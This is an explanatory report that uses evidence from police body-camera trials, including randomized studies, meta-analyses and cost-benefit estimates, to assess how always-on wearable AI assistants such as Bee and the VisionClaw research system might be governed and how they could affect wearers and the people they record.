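# What Police Body Cameras Teach About Governing Always-On Personal AI

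## How body cameras and always-on AI assistants work

A body-worn camera is a small video and audio recorder that a worker fixes to clothing, pointing outward. The best-known users are police officers. Forces in the United Kingdom and Australia began trying the cameras in the 2000s, and most American departments now have them. An always-on assistant is a personal AI system that continuously takes in sound or images, without being asked each time, and can use them to answer questions, keep memories or carry out tasks. Companies sell these assistants as wristbands, pendants and phone attachments, and researchers have built them into glasses.

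Both devices are worn by one person, the wearer, and record other people, the recorded persons, whether they are talking with the wearer or only standing nearby. Police forces have argued for more than a decade over who switches the camera on, who may watch the footage and what it proves, and researchers have tested the cameras in randomized trials. Assistants have no comparable history of debate and testing. The police experience is the closest large body of evidence, but it can guide private users only where the two systems work alike, and they differ in several ways.

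### The path of a police recording

Officers wear body cameras on the chest, collar, shoulder, helmet or glasses, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalog of program evaluations. The lens faces outward, so the recording shows the person in front of the officer and very little of the officer.

Most police body cameras have a pre-event buffer, a short stretch of footage that the camera constantly overwrites and keeps only if the officer starts recording. Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner, writes in *From body cams to subdermals* that cameras can recover up to two minutes this way, which means they must be capturing all the time. Henry, Rojek and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras*, surveyed 699 US police and sheriff's departments in 2025, and 85.3% of those with cameras reported having the buffer. The typical police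 camera is therefore already always on in a narrow sense, though nearly everything it captures in the buffer is overwritten within minutes.

Which footage survives depends on the activation rule, which sets when recording must start and stop and who or what starts it. Most agencies require recording during traffic stops, arrests and searches, and the officer usually has to press the button. Some cameras instead record by default for the whole shift, except in cases such as meetings with informants. The R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, a think-tank study, also describes systems that start recording automatically when an officer switches on the cruiser's lights or draws a Taser. Only eight agencies in the 2025 survey reported such triggers, which seems low even for a sample with many small departments. People have long disagreed about how much choice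 officers should have over when to record.

Of the agencies with cameras, 72.6% stored finished recordings on an outside company's cloud service and 26.5% used their own system, which in a very small department may be a hard drive. Officers label each video by incident type, mostly by hand, and 86.7% of agencies require this. Departments use the labels to find footage and to decide what they can delete. Henry and colleagues asked how long agencies would keep video of a routine event, a traffic stop ending in a written warning. They found that 57.9% would keep it for between a month and a year, 30.9% for one to five years, and 3.3% indefinitely.

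Hardly anyone watches most body camera footage. Supervisors look at encounters that drew a complaint or involved force, or audit a handful of videos every month or quarter. Reviewing an hour of footage properly takes well over an hour, because the reviewer keeps pausing, rewinding and taking notes. Software that transcribes and scans the video could change that, but by 2025 only 20 of the surveyed agencies had adopted any.

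The last stage is disclosure. The police department is normally the custodian, which means it holds the recordings and can release, withhold or delete them. Prosecutors routinely receive footage, and 81.4% of agencies with cameras have a written policy for sharing it with them. Members of the public can also request footage, though about seven in ten agencies get fewer than ten requests a month. Before release, staff must redact faces, license plates and other identifying details. For a 30-minute traffic stop recorded by two cameras, 41% of agencies say redaction takes one to two hours, and 24.3% say it takes three to four.

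### Why police adopted cameras

The American push for police body cameras grew out of a series of deaths. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review of 30 studies, begin with the 2012 killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager, by an armed man posing as a neighborhood watchman. No police officer was involved in that killing. In 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, and in 2015 Freddie Gray died in the custody of the Baltimore police. Bystanders' phone videos brought many incidents from those years to national attention, and the protest movements that followed, especially Black Lives Matter, demanded that police answer for their use of force.

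A presidential task force proposed cameras as one possible remedy, and manufacturers had them ready. The Obama administration announced a plan for $75 million over three years, and the Justice Department then supplied $20 million for cameras in 2015. Civil rights groups also supported cameras, on the condition that rules came with them.

Residents and officers wanted different things from body cameras. Residents hoped the cameras would restrain officers and expose misconduct. Officers were wary at first, but surveys found that they tended to like the cameras more with use, mostly because they saw them as protection against frivolous complaints and one-sided stories.

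US police departments adopted body cameras quickly. In 2013, 32% of local departments gave cameras to at least some of their officers, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *An estimated 32 percent of local police departments were using body-worn cameras* (2015). Henry and colleagues cite 47% for 2016 and 62% for 2020, and their own survey found 91.6% in 2025. The 2025 figure is probably somewhat too high because only 28% of the agencies they approached replied, departments with cameras had more reason to answer, and larger departments are overrepresented. But even among responding agencies with ten officers or fewer, 84.6% had cameras, so adoption has very likely risen a lot since 2020. About nine in ten agencies with a program had equipped all their officers or all their staff.

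### Why being recorded might change behavior

Much of the hope for body cameras rested on the assumption that people behave better when they know they are being recorded. Researchers offer two explanations for why they might, and each depends on different conditions.

Deterrence theory holds that people refrain from wrongdoing when they expect to be caught and punished. A camera raises the perceived chance of getting caught. It restrains an officer only if the officer remembers it, expects somebody to look at the footage, and expects consequences if the footage shows misconduct. The expectation of review seems weak in ordinary encounters, because people review so little footage. It should be stronger when a review is likely, such as after an officer uses force or someone files a complaint.

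The self-awareness explanation holds that people who feel observed become conscious of their own conduct and move it toward what others find acceptable, even without a threat of punishment. They only need to notice the camera. But Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which citizens usually could not remember whether the officer had worn one, and officers also forget about their cameras.

In practice researchers tend to blend the two. Barak Ariel and colleagues, who ran what was probably the first randomized trial of police cameras, argued in later work that awareness of being filmed makes people follow rules "primarily because of the perceived certainty of punishment". They have also used the theory to explain why cameras might increase assaults on officers, since officers who are too self-conscious may hesitate and lose control of a situation. That could well happen, but a theory that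 fits both a fall and a rise in assaults is difficult to test. The trials have found no consistent effect on the use of force, and it is also hard to tell from them whose behavior changed. If officers with cameras use less force, they may be holding back, or citizens may be calmer and give them less cause.

### The same path for an assistant

The clearest example of an always-on AI assistant on sale in late 2026 is Bee, from a startup that Amazon bought in 2025. Amazon launched two new models on October 15, 2026, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*. The Bee Frontier is a $74.99 wristband that also clips to clothing, and the Bee Eclipse is a $99.99 device the size of a credit card that attaches to the back of a phone. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, reports that the Frontier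 went on sale immediately and the Eclipse had no release date. Rao also reports that the batteries last up to 21 days; with that battery life, users rarely need to turn the recorder off to charge it.

The Bee wearable has a set of microphones and no camera, and a single button turns it on and off. Total Retail's *Amazon Buying AI Wearables Startup Bee* described the earlier model as recording everything it picked up unless the wearer muted it by hand. Most police officers, by contrast, must act to start a recording.

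Police footage mostly sits unwatched until somebody has a reason to open it, while an assistant's software processes conversations as they come in because that is the product's purpose. The software turns speech into a transcript, and then into summaries, reminders and suggested tasks that the wearer reads in a phone app. These are derived records, meaning anything software makes from raw capture (the original sound and images).

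It is less clear how much raw sound remains afterwards. Reuters' *Amazon launches two new portable AI listening devices* (2026) describes the devices as listening and recording throughout the day. Siegler, a technology columnist who used one, writes in *Bee Here Now* (2026) that it can make recordings but mostly produced summaries. Amazon says customers can delete their data, including transcripts and summaries, at any time.

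Siegler's account also shows some of what the derived records contain. The Bee identified Siegler's family members by name, though Siegler had never entered their voices. Later, a hotel charged Siegler for a drink Siegler had not ordered. The Bee had captured the conversation with the bartender, and its summary matched Siegler's own memory. Siegler calls the summaries "Maybe not 100% accurate", but good enough to aid recall. In the column, Siegler does not mention telling the bartender about the device. This is one enthusiast's experience over a few weeks at most, but in it a record went from capture to evidence in a dispute without a custodian, redaction or a request form.

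Bee's records also accumulate. GeekWire reports that one feature looks for patterns across weeks of conversations and another connects conversations to the wearer's email and calendar. Rival companies are also expanding what their products can do. The Friend pendant gained a speaker in July 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*). Plaud, which makes AI note-takers and has two million users, was planning a wearable that would feed what it hears directly to AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself (Siddiqui, 2026, *Forget basic transcriptions*). In September, Meta announced a handheld device for its personal agent, Muse, one of many such gadgets covered in CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets*.

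Meta has also tested unreleased glasses that would take a photo every few seconds and sample sound all day. The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Meta said it would not store the raw footage. Data that software extracts from the footage could still be used to train AI.

### VisionClaw, an assistant that acts

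Companies publish little about how their products work internally. A research system called VisionClaw is better documented. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *VisionClaw* and built it on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which anyone can buy. Shipments of smart glasses like these, without displays, more than doubled in 2025, according to market research cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Most of those glasses presumably run nothing like VisionClaw, but people are already wearing the hardware.

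The glasses send sound and video to a phone app. The app sends the audio and about one compressed image per second to Gemini Live, a Google AI model that can hold a spoken conversation. If the wearer asks a question, Gemini answers aloud. If the wearer requests an action, Gemini writes an instruction (say, to add eggs to a shopping list) and the app forwards it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on the wearer's own computer or a rented server. OpenClaw can browse the web, write email, search stored memories and handle files. It does the task and returns the result, which Gemini speaks to the wearer.

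Four members of the research team used the system in their daily lives in February and March 2026. They made 555 spoken requests, each of which led the agent to perform an average of 3.2 operations. The system logged each command, operation and response, along with the time. An assistant log consists of such entries, the captured material and anything software derives from that material. Unlike a police recording, it holds the wearer's own questions and orders as well as other people's words.

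During those weeks, one wearer realized partway through a casual conversation that it was worth keeping and said "save this conversation to memory". The system could do this because it had been taking in sound all along. This resembles a body camera's pre-event buffer, except that the wearer kept an entry in a searchable memory. Another wearer asked about a printed paper that had already moved out of view, and the system used visual information it had captured earlier.

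The study is limited as evidence about daily life. The wearers had built the system themselves, and they used it for 25.8 hours, or about 28 minutes per active day, so "always-on" here describes fairly short sessions. Liu and colleagues write that privacy worried the wearers less than expected because all the data stayed under the user's control. But the live stream passed through Google's service, so this explanation overstates the user's control.

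A separate laboratory test with 12 participants showed how derived records go wrong. When participants used VisionClaw to turn a printed receipt into a note with the shop, items and total, they succeeded only 58% of the time, largely because the system misread small print.

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, give a compact way to state what such a system adds to a camera. Slightly simplified, their formula is

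(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q)

Here o is what the glasses observe, s is the stored state (including personal memory) and q is what the user wants. The system outputs feedback y, an updated state s′ and, optionally, an action α. A conventional body camera takes in o and produces a file, and yesterday's footage has no effect on what it does today. Zhang and colleagues also rank systems from L0 to L5. L0 systems only capture, L3 systems have lasting memory, L4 systems can take authorized actions and L5 systems link with robots. The usual police camera would be L0. Bee isn't a pair of glasses but fits the scheme well enough, and it has the lasting memory of L3. VisionClaw is an attempt at L4.

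### Five differences that affect what carries over

A finding about police cameras should apply to assistants only if its cause is also present in private life. Five differences matter most in judging whether it is.

1. Who owns the device. A police department owns the camera and controls the footage, and the officer is an employee using the department's equipment. A Bee belongs to its wearer, who can erase a transcript at will, while a company runs the service behind it. The custodian's role may therefore be split between a private person and a firm, and neither is a public agency that residents can petition for a recording.

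2. Whether anyone can discipline the wearer. In the early years officers often just forgot to switch their cameras on, and departments responded with activation rules and penalties. Private wearers are subject to the law but have no supervisor checking their recordings. Deterrence loses much of its force there, at least as a restraint on the wearer. Workplaces are the exception. Sampson notes that body cameras have spread to firefighters, emergency departments and shops, and an employer that issues assistants could write rules for them much as a police chief does.

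3. Who holds power in the encounter. The officer can detain, arrest and use force, and the public case for cameras was largely a case for checking that power. An assistant has no fixed place in this. Siegler was a customer disputing a bill with a hotel. The next wearer may be a manager talking to a subordinate, or a parent with a child. A recording rule that protects the weaker party in one of these conversations could expose the weaker party in another.

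4. What remains afterwards. Police programs keep the original video, and anyone with access can replay it when two accounts conflict. (AI-written police reports now add derived records on that side too.) An assistant may keep only the summary. If the software attributed a remark to the wrong person and the sound is gone, nobody can check. Deleting raw capture reduces one privacy risk and makes the surviving record harder to challenge, and it's not obvious which matters more to the recorded person.

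5. Whether the device acts. Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting memory and the authority to act change who answers for what: a user can retry a question that got a wrong answer, but a false memory or an unauthorized purchase can affect people long after the moment of capture. Recorded persons have a new worry as well. Liu and colleagues contrast the thought that someone might be recording with the thought that "that person's AI might be identifying and searching me". The police trials compared officers with and without recorders, so they give no direct evidence on how people respond to that.

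## What trials found about the officers who wear cameras

If recording makes people behave better, officers who wear cameras should use less force and draw fewer complaints than similar officers who don't. Researchers have tested this in randomized trials, where chance decides who wears a camera, or when. Randomizing tends to make the groups alike in other respects, so any later difference between them probably comes from the cameras. The first trial seemed to show a very large effect. The largest trials since then have shown little or no effect on force and mixed effects on complaints.

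### Rialto

Rialto, a city of about 100,000 people in California, started that first trial in February 2012. Over the next year, it randomly assigned 988 police shifts to have cameras or not. The 54 officers in the trial worked both kinds of shift, so the same officer might wear a camera one day and not the next. On camera shifts, they recorded all their contacts with the public and told people the camera was running.

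Barak Ariel, William Farrar and Alex Sutherland reported in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (2015) that officers were about twice as likely to use force on shifts without cameras. Complaints fell from 0.7 per 1,000 contacts with the public before the trial to 0.07. A federal judge had already cited the findings in 2013, in a ruling against the New York police over stop-and-frisk searches.

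The two results use different comparisons. The force figure compares camera shifts with other shifts in the same year, which is the comparison randomizing was meant to allow. But the numbers were small, and Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021) note in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* that even a 52% reduction in force was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If cameras had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large more than one time in twenty.

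The complaints figure compares the trial year with the year before, so it also reflects anything else that changed in Rialto. It is also based on very few complaints. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) lists a site with 54 officers and 988 shifts, almost certainly Rialto, where complaints fell from 24 to 3. Two of those three came from shifts with cameras, so the drop wasn't due to whether officers wore a camera on a given shift.

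### Washington, DC

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes a much larger trial, which randomly assigned officers instead of shifts. Of the 2,224 members of Washington's Metropolitan Police Department in the trial, 1,189 got cameras and 1,035 did not. The department distributed the cameras district by district between June 2015 and May 2016. The researchers published their planned analysis before they had any outcome data, and two teams analyzed the data independently.

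Officers mostly stuck to their assignments. Those assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and those not assigned cameras uploaded 14 (some had obtained cameras anyway). The main analysis, which covered 1,922 officers in the seven police districts, found no clear effect on any measured outcome. The best estimates were that cameras added 74 uses of force (standard error 87) and 57 complaints (standard error 41) per 1,000 officers per year. Researchers generally treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error, and neither estimate was that large.

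Officers without cameras averaged 0.81 uses of force a year, so an extra 74 uses per 1,000 officers is a rise of about 9%. Williams and colleagues put the plausible range between a 12% fall and a 30% rise. Yokum and colleagues say their sample was large enough to detect small effects, which seems overstated given that range. Washington's results rule out anything like Rialto's halving of force, but they are consistent with a 10% reduction.

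The researchers looked for reasons why the trial might have missed a real effect. Effects were small and insignificant in all seven districts, even though the districts differed a good deal, which is some evidence that the result wasn't peculiar to Washington. Officers also appear to have turned their cameras on, since on 98% of days in 2016 the department had at least one video per call attended by an officer with a camera. To test whether bystanders' phones and street cameras had already changed behavior as much as filming could, the researchers looked at use of force at night, when fewer of those cameras are around, and again found no detectable effect. Two possibilities remained. Officers and civilians may stop noticing the body cameras, or the cameras may also have changed how officers without them behaved.

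### Thirty studies pooled

The 2020 Campbell review by Lum and colleagues combined Rialto, Washington and 28 other studies, 20 of the 30 being randomized trials. To put different studies on one scale, the reviewers used a ratio of changes:

RIRR = (T₂ ÷ T₁) ÷ (C₂ ÷ C₁)

T is the rate of incidents among officers with cameras and C is the rate in the comparison group, with 1 and 2 marking the periods before and after cameras. Suppose use-of-force incidents fall from 50 to 40 among officers with cameras and from 50 to 45 in the comparison group. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, which is a relative fall of 11%. Where a study had no figures from before the cameras, the reviewers compared the two groups afterwards.

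| Outcome | Studies | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 26 | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints against officers | 22 | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Arrests | 13 | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity officers start themselves | 8 | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |

The confidence interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. Only the interval for complaints excludes zero, by a small margin.

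The review's best estimate is that a department that would record 100 uses of force a year without cameras would record about 93 with them. The interval runs from about 81 to 108, so the data are consistent with a useful reduction or a modest increase. Even a true fall to 93 would be hard for the police chief to spot, because a count that averages 100 often comes out ten higher or lower in a given year by chance.

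The interval describes the average across departments. Individual departments vary much more, so the average effect is a poor guide to what will happen in any one of them. If the review's estimate of that variation is about right, a rough calculation gives a range of 50 to 170 incidents for a single department.

### Why early and later results differ

Some of the disagreement between trials is probably noise. Few officers use force often, so estimates from small trials can be far off. A trial in Spokane, Washington, with 149 officers estimated the effect on force at −22%, with an interval from −61% to +55%. Rialto's trial had about a third as many officers. Striking early results from small samples often shrink in larger repeat trials, which could account for much of the gap between the Rialto and Washington, DC, results.

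Another explanation is spillover, which happens when cameras also affect people in a trial's comparison group and so shrink the difference between the groups. If a trial randomizes shifts, an officer who is careful on a shift with a camera may stay careful on the next shift without one. If it randomizes officers, those without cameras often work alongside colleagues who have them. In Washington, officers from both groups answered about a third of calls together. Lum and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the studies probably had one of these problems.

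The most dramatic case for spillover is the multisite complaints trial that Ariel and colleagues reported in 2016. It covered seven police departments in two English-speaking countries, with 1,847 officers and 4,264 randomized shifts. In the year before the trial, people filed 1,539 complaints against officers. During the trial, they filed complaints at a rate of 113 a year, a fall of 93%. But officers drew about as many complaints on shifts with cameras (27) as on shifts without them (30).

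Ariel and colleagues call this "contagious accountability". They think officers learned from repeated exposure how to behave on camera and kept behaving that way when the camera was off, and that the new scrutiny affected whole departments. They write that, "perhaps naively", they "find it difficult to consider alternatives" when complaints fall by nearly 100%.

The study had no departments without cameras to compare against, so other changes in those years could explain some or all of the fall. The 113 is also scaled up from the 57 complaints that arose during trial shifts. If the earlier 1,539 included complaints from any other police work, the two figures don't count the same thing, and part of the fall isn't real. There is reason to suspect such an error, because a 93% drop is so far from what other trials found.

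A Boston trial described by Williams and colleagues provides better evidence for spillover. Researchers randomly chose one district from each of five pairs, then randomly gave cameras to about half of the participating officers in the chosen districts. Officers with cameras received 50% fewer complaints than colleagues without them in the same districts. Those colleagues still received 38.3% fewer complaints than officers in the districts without any cameras. Comparing officers only within the camera districts would have missed a large part of the effect.

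Washington's researchers also checked whether cameras had improved everyone's conduct, which should have reduced force and complaints in both groups after the rollout. They found no such change in either group.

To limit spillover, New York's trial, the largest so far with 3,889 officers, randomized whole precincts so that officers with and without cameras would seldom work together. Complaints fell by 21.1%, while force rose by 1.9%, with an interval from −26% to +40%. Spillover therefore probably hides some of the effect on complaints in other trials, but the argument that it hides a large effect on force is much weaker. In the Campbell review, force fell by about 7% in trials that randomized shifts, in trials that randomized officers, and in the four studies with the least risk of spillover.

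Most studies also have a measurement problem, because their counts of force incidents come from reports that officers write themselves. An officer who knows that a shove is on video has more reason to report it, so cameras could reduce force while raising the recorded count. Yokum and colleagues doubt that cameras had a large effect on unreported incidents when the effect on reported ones was so small. That is a reasonable judgment, but administrative records can't test it.

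The reporting effect may have been large in New York, where officers with cameras recorded 38.8% more stops and reviewers more often ruled those stops illegal. Cameras may have led officers to make more illegal stops, but it seems at least as likely that officers had been leaving doubtful stops unrecorded and the video made that risky.

Cameras can also make people more or less willing to complain. A person who was rude on video may decide not to, while someone who once expected the officer's word to win may now feel that complaining is worth the trouble. A drop in complaints is the best-supported finding in this literature, but its meaning is unclear. Officers may have treated people better, or people may have complained less about the same treatment.

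The criminologist Michael White has argued that troubled departments have more room to improve with cameras, while a well-run one may gain little. Lum and colleagues tested this by comparing five studies from places that had recently gone through a federal review, a reform agreement or an inquiry after a serious incident with studies from elsewhere. Complaints fell by 38% in those places and by 10% elsewhere. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086), and many studies didn't report whether the department had such a history. The year in which a department adopted cameras made no detectable difference. Activation rules, which determine how much choice officers have over recording, may also affect their use of force.

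### National comparisons

Instead of running trials, other researchers have compared whole departments that adopted cameras in different years. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in departments that have just adopted cameras with the change over the same period in departments that haven't yet. It captures spillover between colleagues because the whole department counts as treated. Its weakness is that departments choose when to buy cameras and may be changing other things at the same time.

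Taeho Kim applied this method to 2,380 departments in a 2020 study that Williams and colleagues summarize. Kim used the delay between deciding to buy cameras and deploying them to separate the cameras' effect from that of whatever prompted the purchase. Killings by police fell by 41% after adoption, with an interval from 2% to 76%. In New Jersey, which has more detailed records, all uses of force fell by 20% and those causing injury by 42%. Kim looked at injuries separately because they are harder for an officer to leave out of a report.

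These effects are much larger than those the randomized trials found, and they are hard to reconcile with the national trend. FWD.us, an advocacy group, cites counts of 1,028 people killed by US police in 2014 and 1,314 in 2025, a period in which most departments acquired cameras. Many other things affect police killings, so this trend doesn't measure the effect of cameras. But if cameras cut killings by around 40%, something else must have pushed them up a great deal. The low end of Kim's interval, a fall of a few percent, is easier to believe.

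Newer work suggests that averages may hide changes in whom police arrest. Headley, Baker and Kang (2025), in *Body‐worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion*, followed 697 local police agencies from 2008 to 2019. After agencies adopted cameras, arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5%, and arrests of White people did not change significantly. Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice*, a collection of research summaries, adds that the fall was clearest for alcohol-related offenses, where officers have wide discretion. Arrests for more serious crimes did not fall similarly, and arrests of White people for weapon offenses rose.

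This pattern makes sense if cameras mostly affect optional decisions. An officer can let a drunk person walk home but will rarely ignore a gun, and in a weapons case the video is useful evidence. The Campbell review's single figure for all arrests could not have shown such a split. However, in that review, studies without randomization found 13.5% fewer arrests with cameras, while the randomized trials found 2.4% more, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Some of the 5.5% may therefore reflect the study method. Effects may also continue after arrest. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) attributes a 10.5% fall in incarceration rates for Black people to North Carolina's camera rollout, though that result also involves prosecutors' decisions.

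### "Ineffective", or worth five times the cost

The US Justice Department's program catalog, CrimeSolutions, uses the Campbell review to rate body cameras "Ineffective" for use of force, officer injuries, arrests, traffic stops, field interviews and officer-initiated calls. Williams and colleagues combined the same review with the New York trial and Kim's study, and concluded that cameras return $4.95 in benefits for each dollar spent.

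The two verdicts treat uncertainty differently. The catalog's rating reflects the absence of a statistically significant effect. That rating is harsh for force, because the interval includes a fall of almost 20%, and failing to detect an effect doesn't show there is none. The six rated outcomes also leave out complaints, the only major outcome the review found to fall significantly. Ratings of single programs can also oversimplify mixed results. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* lists the Phoenix program as "Promising", with fewer complaints but a significant increase in force.

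Williams and colleagues argue that a city should act on the expected costs and benefits, even when the evidence falls short of the usual scientific standard. Their updated estimates are a 16.9% fall in complaints and a 9.6% fall in force, and the interval for force still includes zero (−21.3% to +3.8%). They then work out the yearly benefit for a population of 100,000:

- Such a population has about 144 non-fatal uses of force a year. A cut of 9.6% prevents roughly 14 of them, and at $109,000 each that is worth about $1.5 million.
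- The same percentage cut in police killings is worth about $304,000.
- Fewer complaints are worth about $133,000.

The total is about $1.94 million, against $392,700 for the cameras, which assumes one camera for every two officers.

Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from an effect on force that may not exist. If only complaints improved, the benefits would cover about a third of the cost. The $109,000 value is also questionable because it is an estimate of what people would pay to prevent an aggravated assault, and many studies count handcuffing as force. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and give a range of 0.95 to 26.51 for the benefit-cost ratio.

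Williams and colleagues argue that a city need not wait for proof before it buys something cheap that probably prevents some injuries, and that still seems right. But they overstate their case when they describe a "1 in 7 chance" that cameras have no effect on force. Their p-value of 0.152 means that if cameras had no effect, luck would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in seven. It isn't the probability that cameras have no effect. The paper also discloses that the research group behind it received two small travel grants, of $5,000 each, for other work from Axon, which makes body cameras.

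### Does it matter who volunteers?

A newer review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), written for the American Institutes for Research, pools 18 American studies of police reforms. Ten of them tested cameras, and the rest tested such things as de-escalation training, Taser restrictions and federal oversight. The review reports that force fell by 11% and complaints by 18% after the reforms, but neither figure is statistically significant, and neither is an estimate for cameras alone.

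Jefferys and colleagues also found a 31% reduction in use of force and complaints combined in studies where officers had volunteered. This result does concern cameras, but it rests on only two trials, in Las Vegas and Orlando. Where participation was mandatory, the detailed results show a fall of about 8% (their summary gives 0.1%, apparently by mistake). The difference between the volunteer and mandatory studies could be due to chance.

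Both trials randomly assigned cameras among the volunteers, so they compared willing officers with and without cameras. This comparison can show that cameras helped in those groups, but not that willingness was the reason, because the trials were also among the earliest, when officers may have expected far more scrutiny of their footage than supervisors could deliver.

### Would an assistant change its owner's conduct?

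The result from Las Vegas and Orlando is not a reason for optimism about always-on assistants, even though everyone who buys one is also a volunteer. Those officers volunteered to wear a camera that their employer controlled, in a job with disciplinary rules, whereas someone who buys a Bee does so to get better notes.

The field study of VisionClaw doesn't answer the question either, because it did not compare how wearers treated other people with and without the glasses. Any prediction about owners' conduct has to rely on the police trials, which suggest that recording alone would change little, especially for someone with no supervisor.

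Owners may also forget about the device, as officers do. In Rialto and the multisite trial, officers told the people they met about the camera, and Ariel and colleagues consider that warning essential to the treatment because it prompts both sides to behave. An assistant that listens silently doesn't give people that prompt.

Assistants could be more effective than police cameras because software goes through everything they capture. Williams and colleagues suggest that cameras might have quite different effects once AI can audit footage in bulk. They also cite a study in which officers' behavior changed after supervisors met with them to go over a recent encounter. An assistant could similarly point out to its owner after a meeting that they kept interrupting a colleague. If that worked, it would work through feedback rather than fear of punishment, and it would depend on the owner wanting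 the advice.

*Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* describes randomized trials of Truleo, software that reviews officers' body camera footage. Two of the trials began in Arizona in early 2024 and ran for six months, with 35 officers in Apache Junction and 55 in Casa Grande. The researchers want to know whether officers accept the software and whether it changes their behavior. Like Rialto's trial, these are probably too small to reliably detect a change in the use of force. They could more easily detect changes in ordinary conduct such as courtesy, which comes up in every encounter. Jefferys and colleagues suggest using automated analysis of footage to measure officers' demeanor. Even clearly positive results would apply most directly to AI assistants that an employer issues and monitors.

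Evidence from other workplaces would help with that case, but randomized trials outside policing are rare. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* describes a plan for one. Ticket inspectors are more like ordinary employees than police officers are, but they still enforce rules on people who may not want to cooperate, and the trial focuses mainly on aggression against the inspectors.

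The fall in complaints may carry over to private life more easily than any improvement in conduct. If officers draw fewer complaints because people drop claims that a recording might contradict, the owner of an assistant could get the same advantage without behaving any better. This could happen in arguments over who said what, like the columnist's dispute with a hotel over a drink. Only the owner has a log, so the other person might give up a weak claim, or a fair one that they can't document.

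A trial of assistants could separate these possibilities if it avoided the problems of the police studies. Researchers would need to randomize whole households or teams, because an owner's habits and other people's wariness could both persist on days without the device. They would also need to ask the people around the owner how the owner had treated them. Relying on the owner's account, or on a summary written by the assistant, would have the same weakness as counting uses of force from officers' reports.

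## How recorded people react, and whether visible signals help

A camera can change the behavior of recorded people only if they notice it, and in the studies that Lum and colleagues cite, most could not remember seeing one afterwards. Makers of AI glasses face the same problem with a smaller device, and they usually address it with an indicator light. Police forces and transport companies have already tried stickers, badges and spoken warnings, with mixed results.

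### Do people notice the camera?

Asking people afterwards whether they noticed a camera relies on their memory, which is imperfect. A driver might see the camera, watch their language for five minutes and then forget about it. In the summer of 2023, a Danish research team ran a 20-day pilot with ten ticket inspectors and gathered slightly more direct evidence by spending two working days observing inspectors who wore cameras. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* reports that few passengers noticed the cameras. Two days is a short time, and an observer has to guess from a glance or a remark whether a passenger has seen the camera, but the observations are consistent with the interviews.

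Flight (2018) points out in *Opening Up the Black Box* that evaluations of body cameras often overlook how visible the cameras are. Of the 30 studies in the Campbell review, 16 took place in agencies that required officers to tell people about the camera and three in agencies that did not. The reviewers could not determine the policy for the other 11. Even where officers were required to tell people, they may not have done so. When a trial finds no effect on the public, people may not have cared about the camera, or they may not have known it was there.

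Barak Ariel told Security Magazine that the spoken warning may be what makes cameras work, but the trials rarely separate the warning's effect from the camera's. In a Uruguayan study in the Campbell review, for example, one group of officers wore cameras and read a script, and the other did neither.

### Assaults on people who wear cameras

In 2016 Ariel and colleagues reported that, across ten trials around the world, assaults on officers were about 15% more frequent on shifts with cameras, although many officers had hoped that cameras would calm the public. In *Paradoxical Effects of Self-Awareness of Being Observed* (2017), they attributed the increase to excessive self-awareness in officers.

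Jacques (2016) reports in *Evidence in focus* that other researchers urged caution about the assault figures almost at once. One good reason for caution is that officers report these assaults themselves, so cameras may raise the recorded count, as with uses of force. Lum and colleagues thought this bias probably affected the studies they reviewed.

The review's pooled estimate is that assaults and resistance rise by 15.9% with cameras (95% confidence interval −4.9% to +41.3%). A department that would otherwise record 100 such incidents a year would record about 116, with a plausible range of 95 to 141. The pooled figure is close to Ariel's 15%, but it doesn't independently confirm that result because the review includes the same ten sites. The evidence makes a large calming effect on the public unlikely, but it doesn't establish that cameras provoke people.

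A trial in British railway stations had a much better result. *Reducing Assaults Against Staff Using Body-Worn Cameras (BWCs) in Railway Stations* (Ariel, Newton and colleagues, 2019) covers the 33 stations in England and Wales with the most recorded assaults on staff. For six months, everyone working at the ticket gates in about half of the stations wore a camera. These stations averaged about two assaults on gate staff, against four at the others, which the researchers put at a 47% reduction in the odds. For all station employees, the average was nine assaults at the stations with cameras and twelve at the others, a 26% reduction.

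Ariel and colleagues take the second result as a sign that cameras also protected coworkers who didn't wear them. The numbers give this little support. The wider count seems to include the gate staff, and if so, they account for two of the three assaults avoided at each station. That leaves about one for everyone else, and these figures are rounded averages.

The main result is stronger, though it is based on only about 100 assaults. The Danish team objects that 33 stations are too few for chance to even out their differences, so a couple of unusually violent stations in one group could distort the comparison. The team adds that official records mostly capture serious incidents and miss the insults and threats that staff meet more often. But cameras also give staff more reason to report assaults, which would make a reduction harder to detect. Cameras probably prevented some assaults at these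 stations, but the estimated 47% reduction is uncertain.

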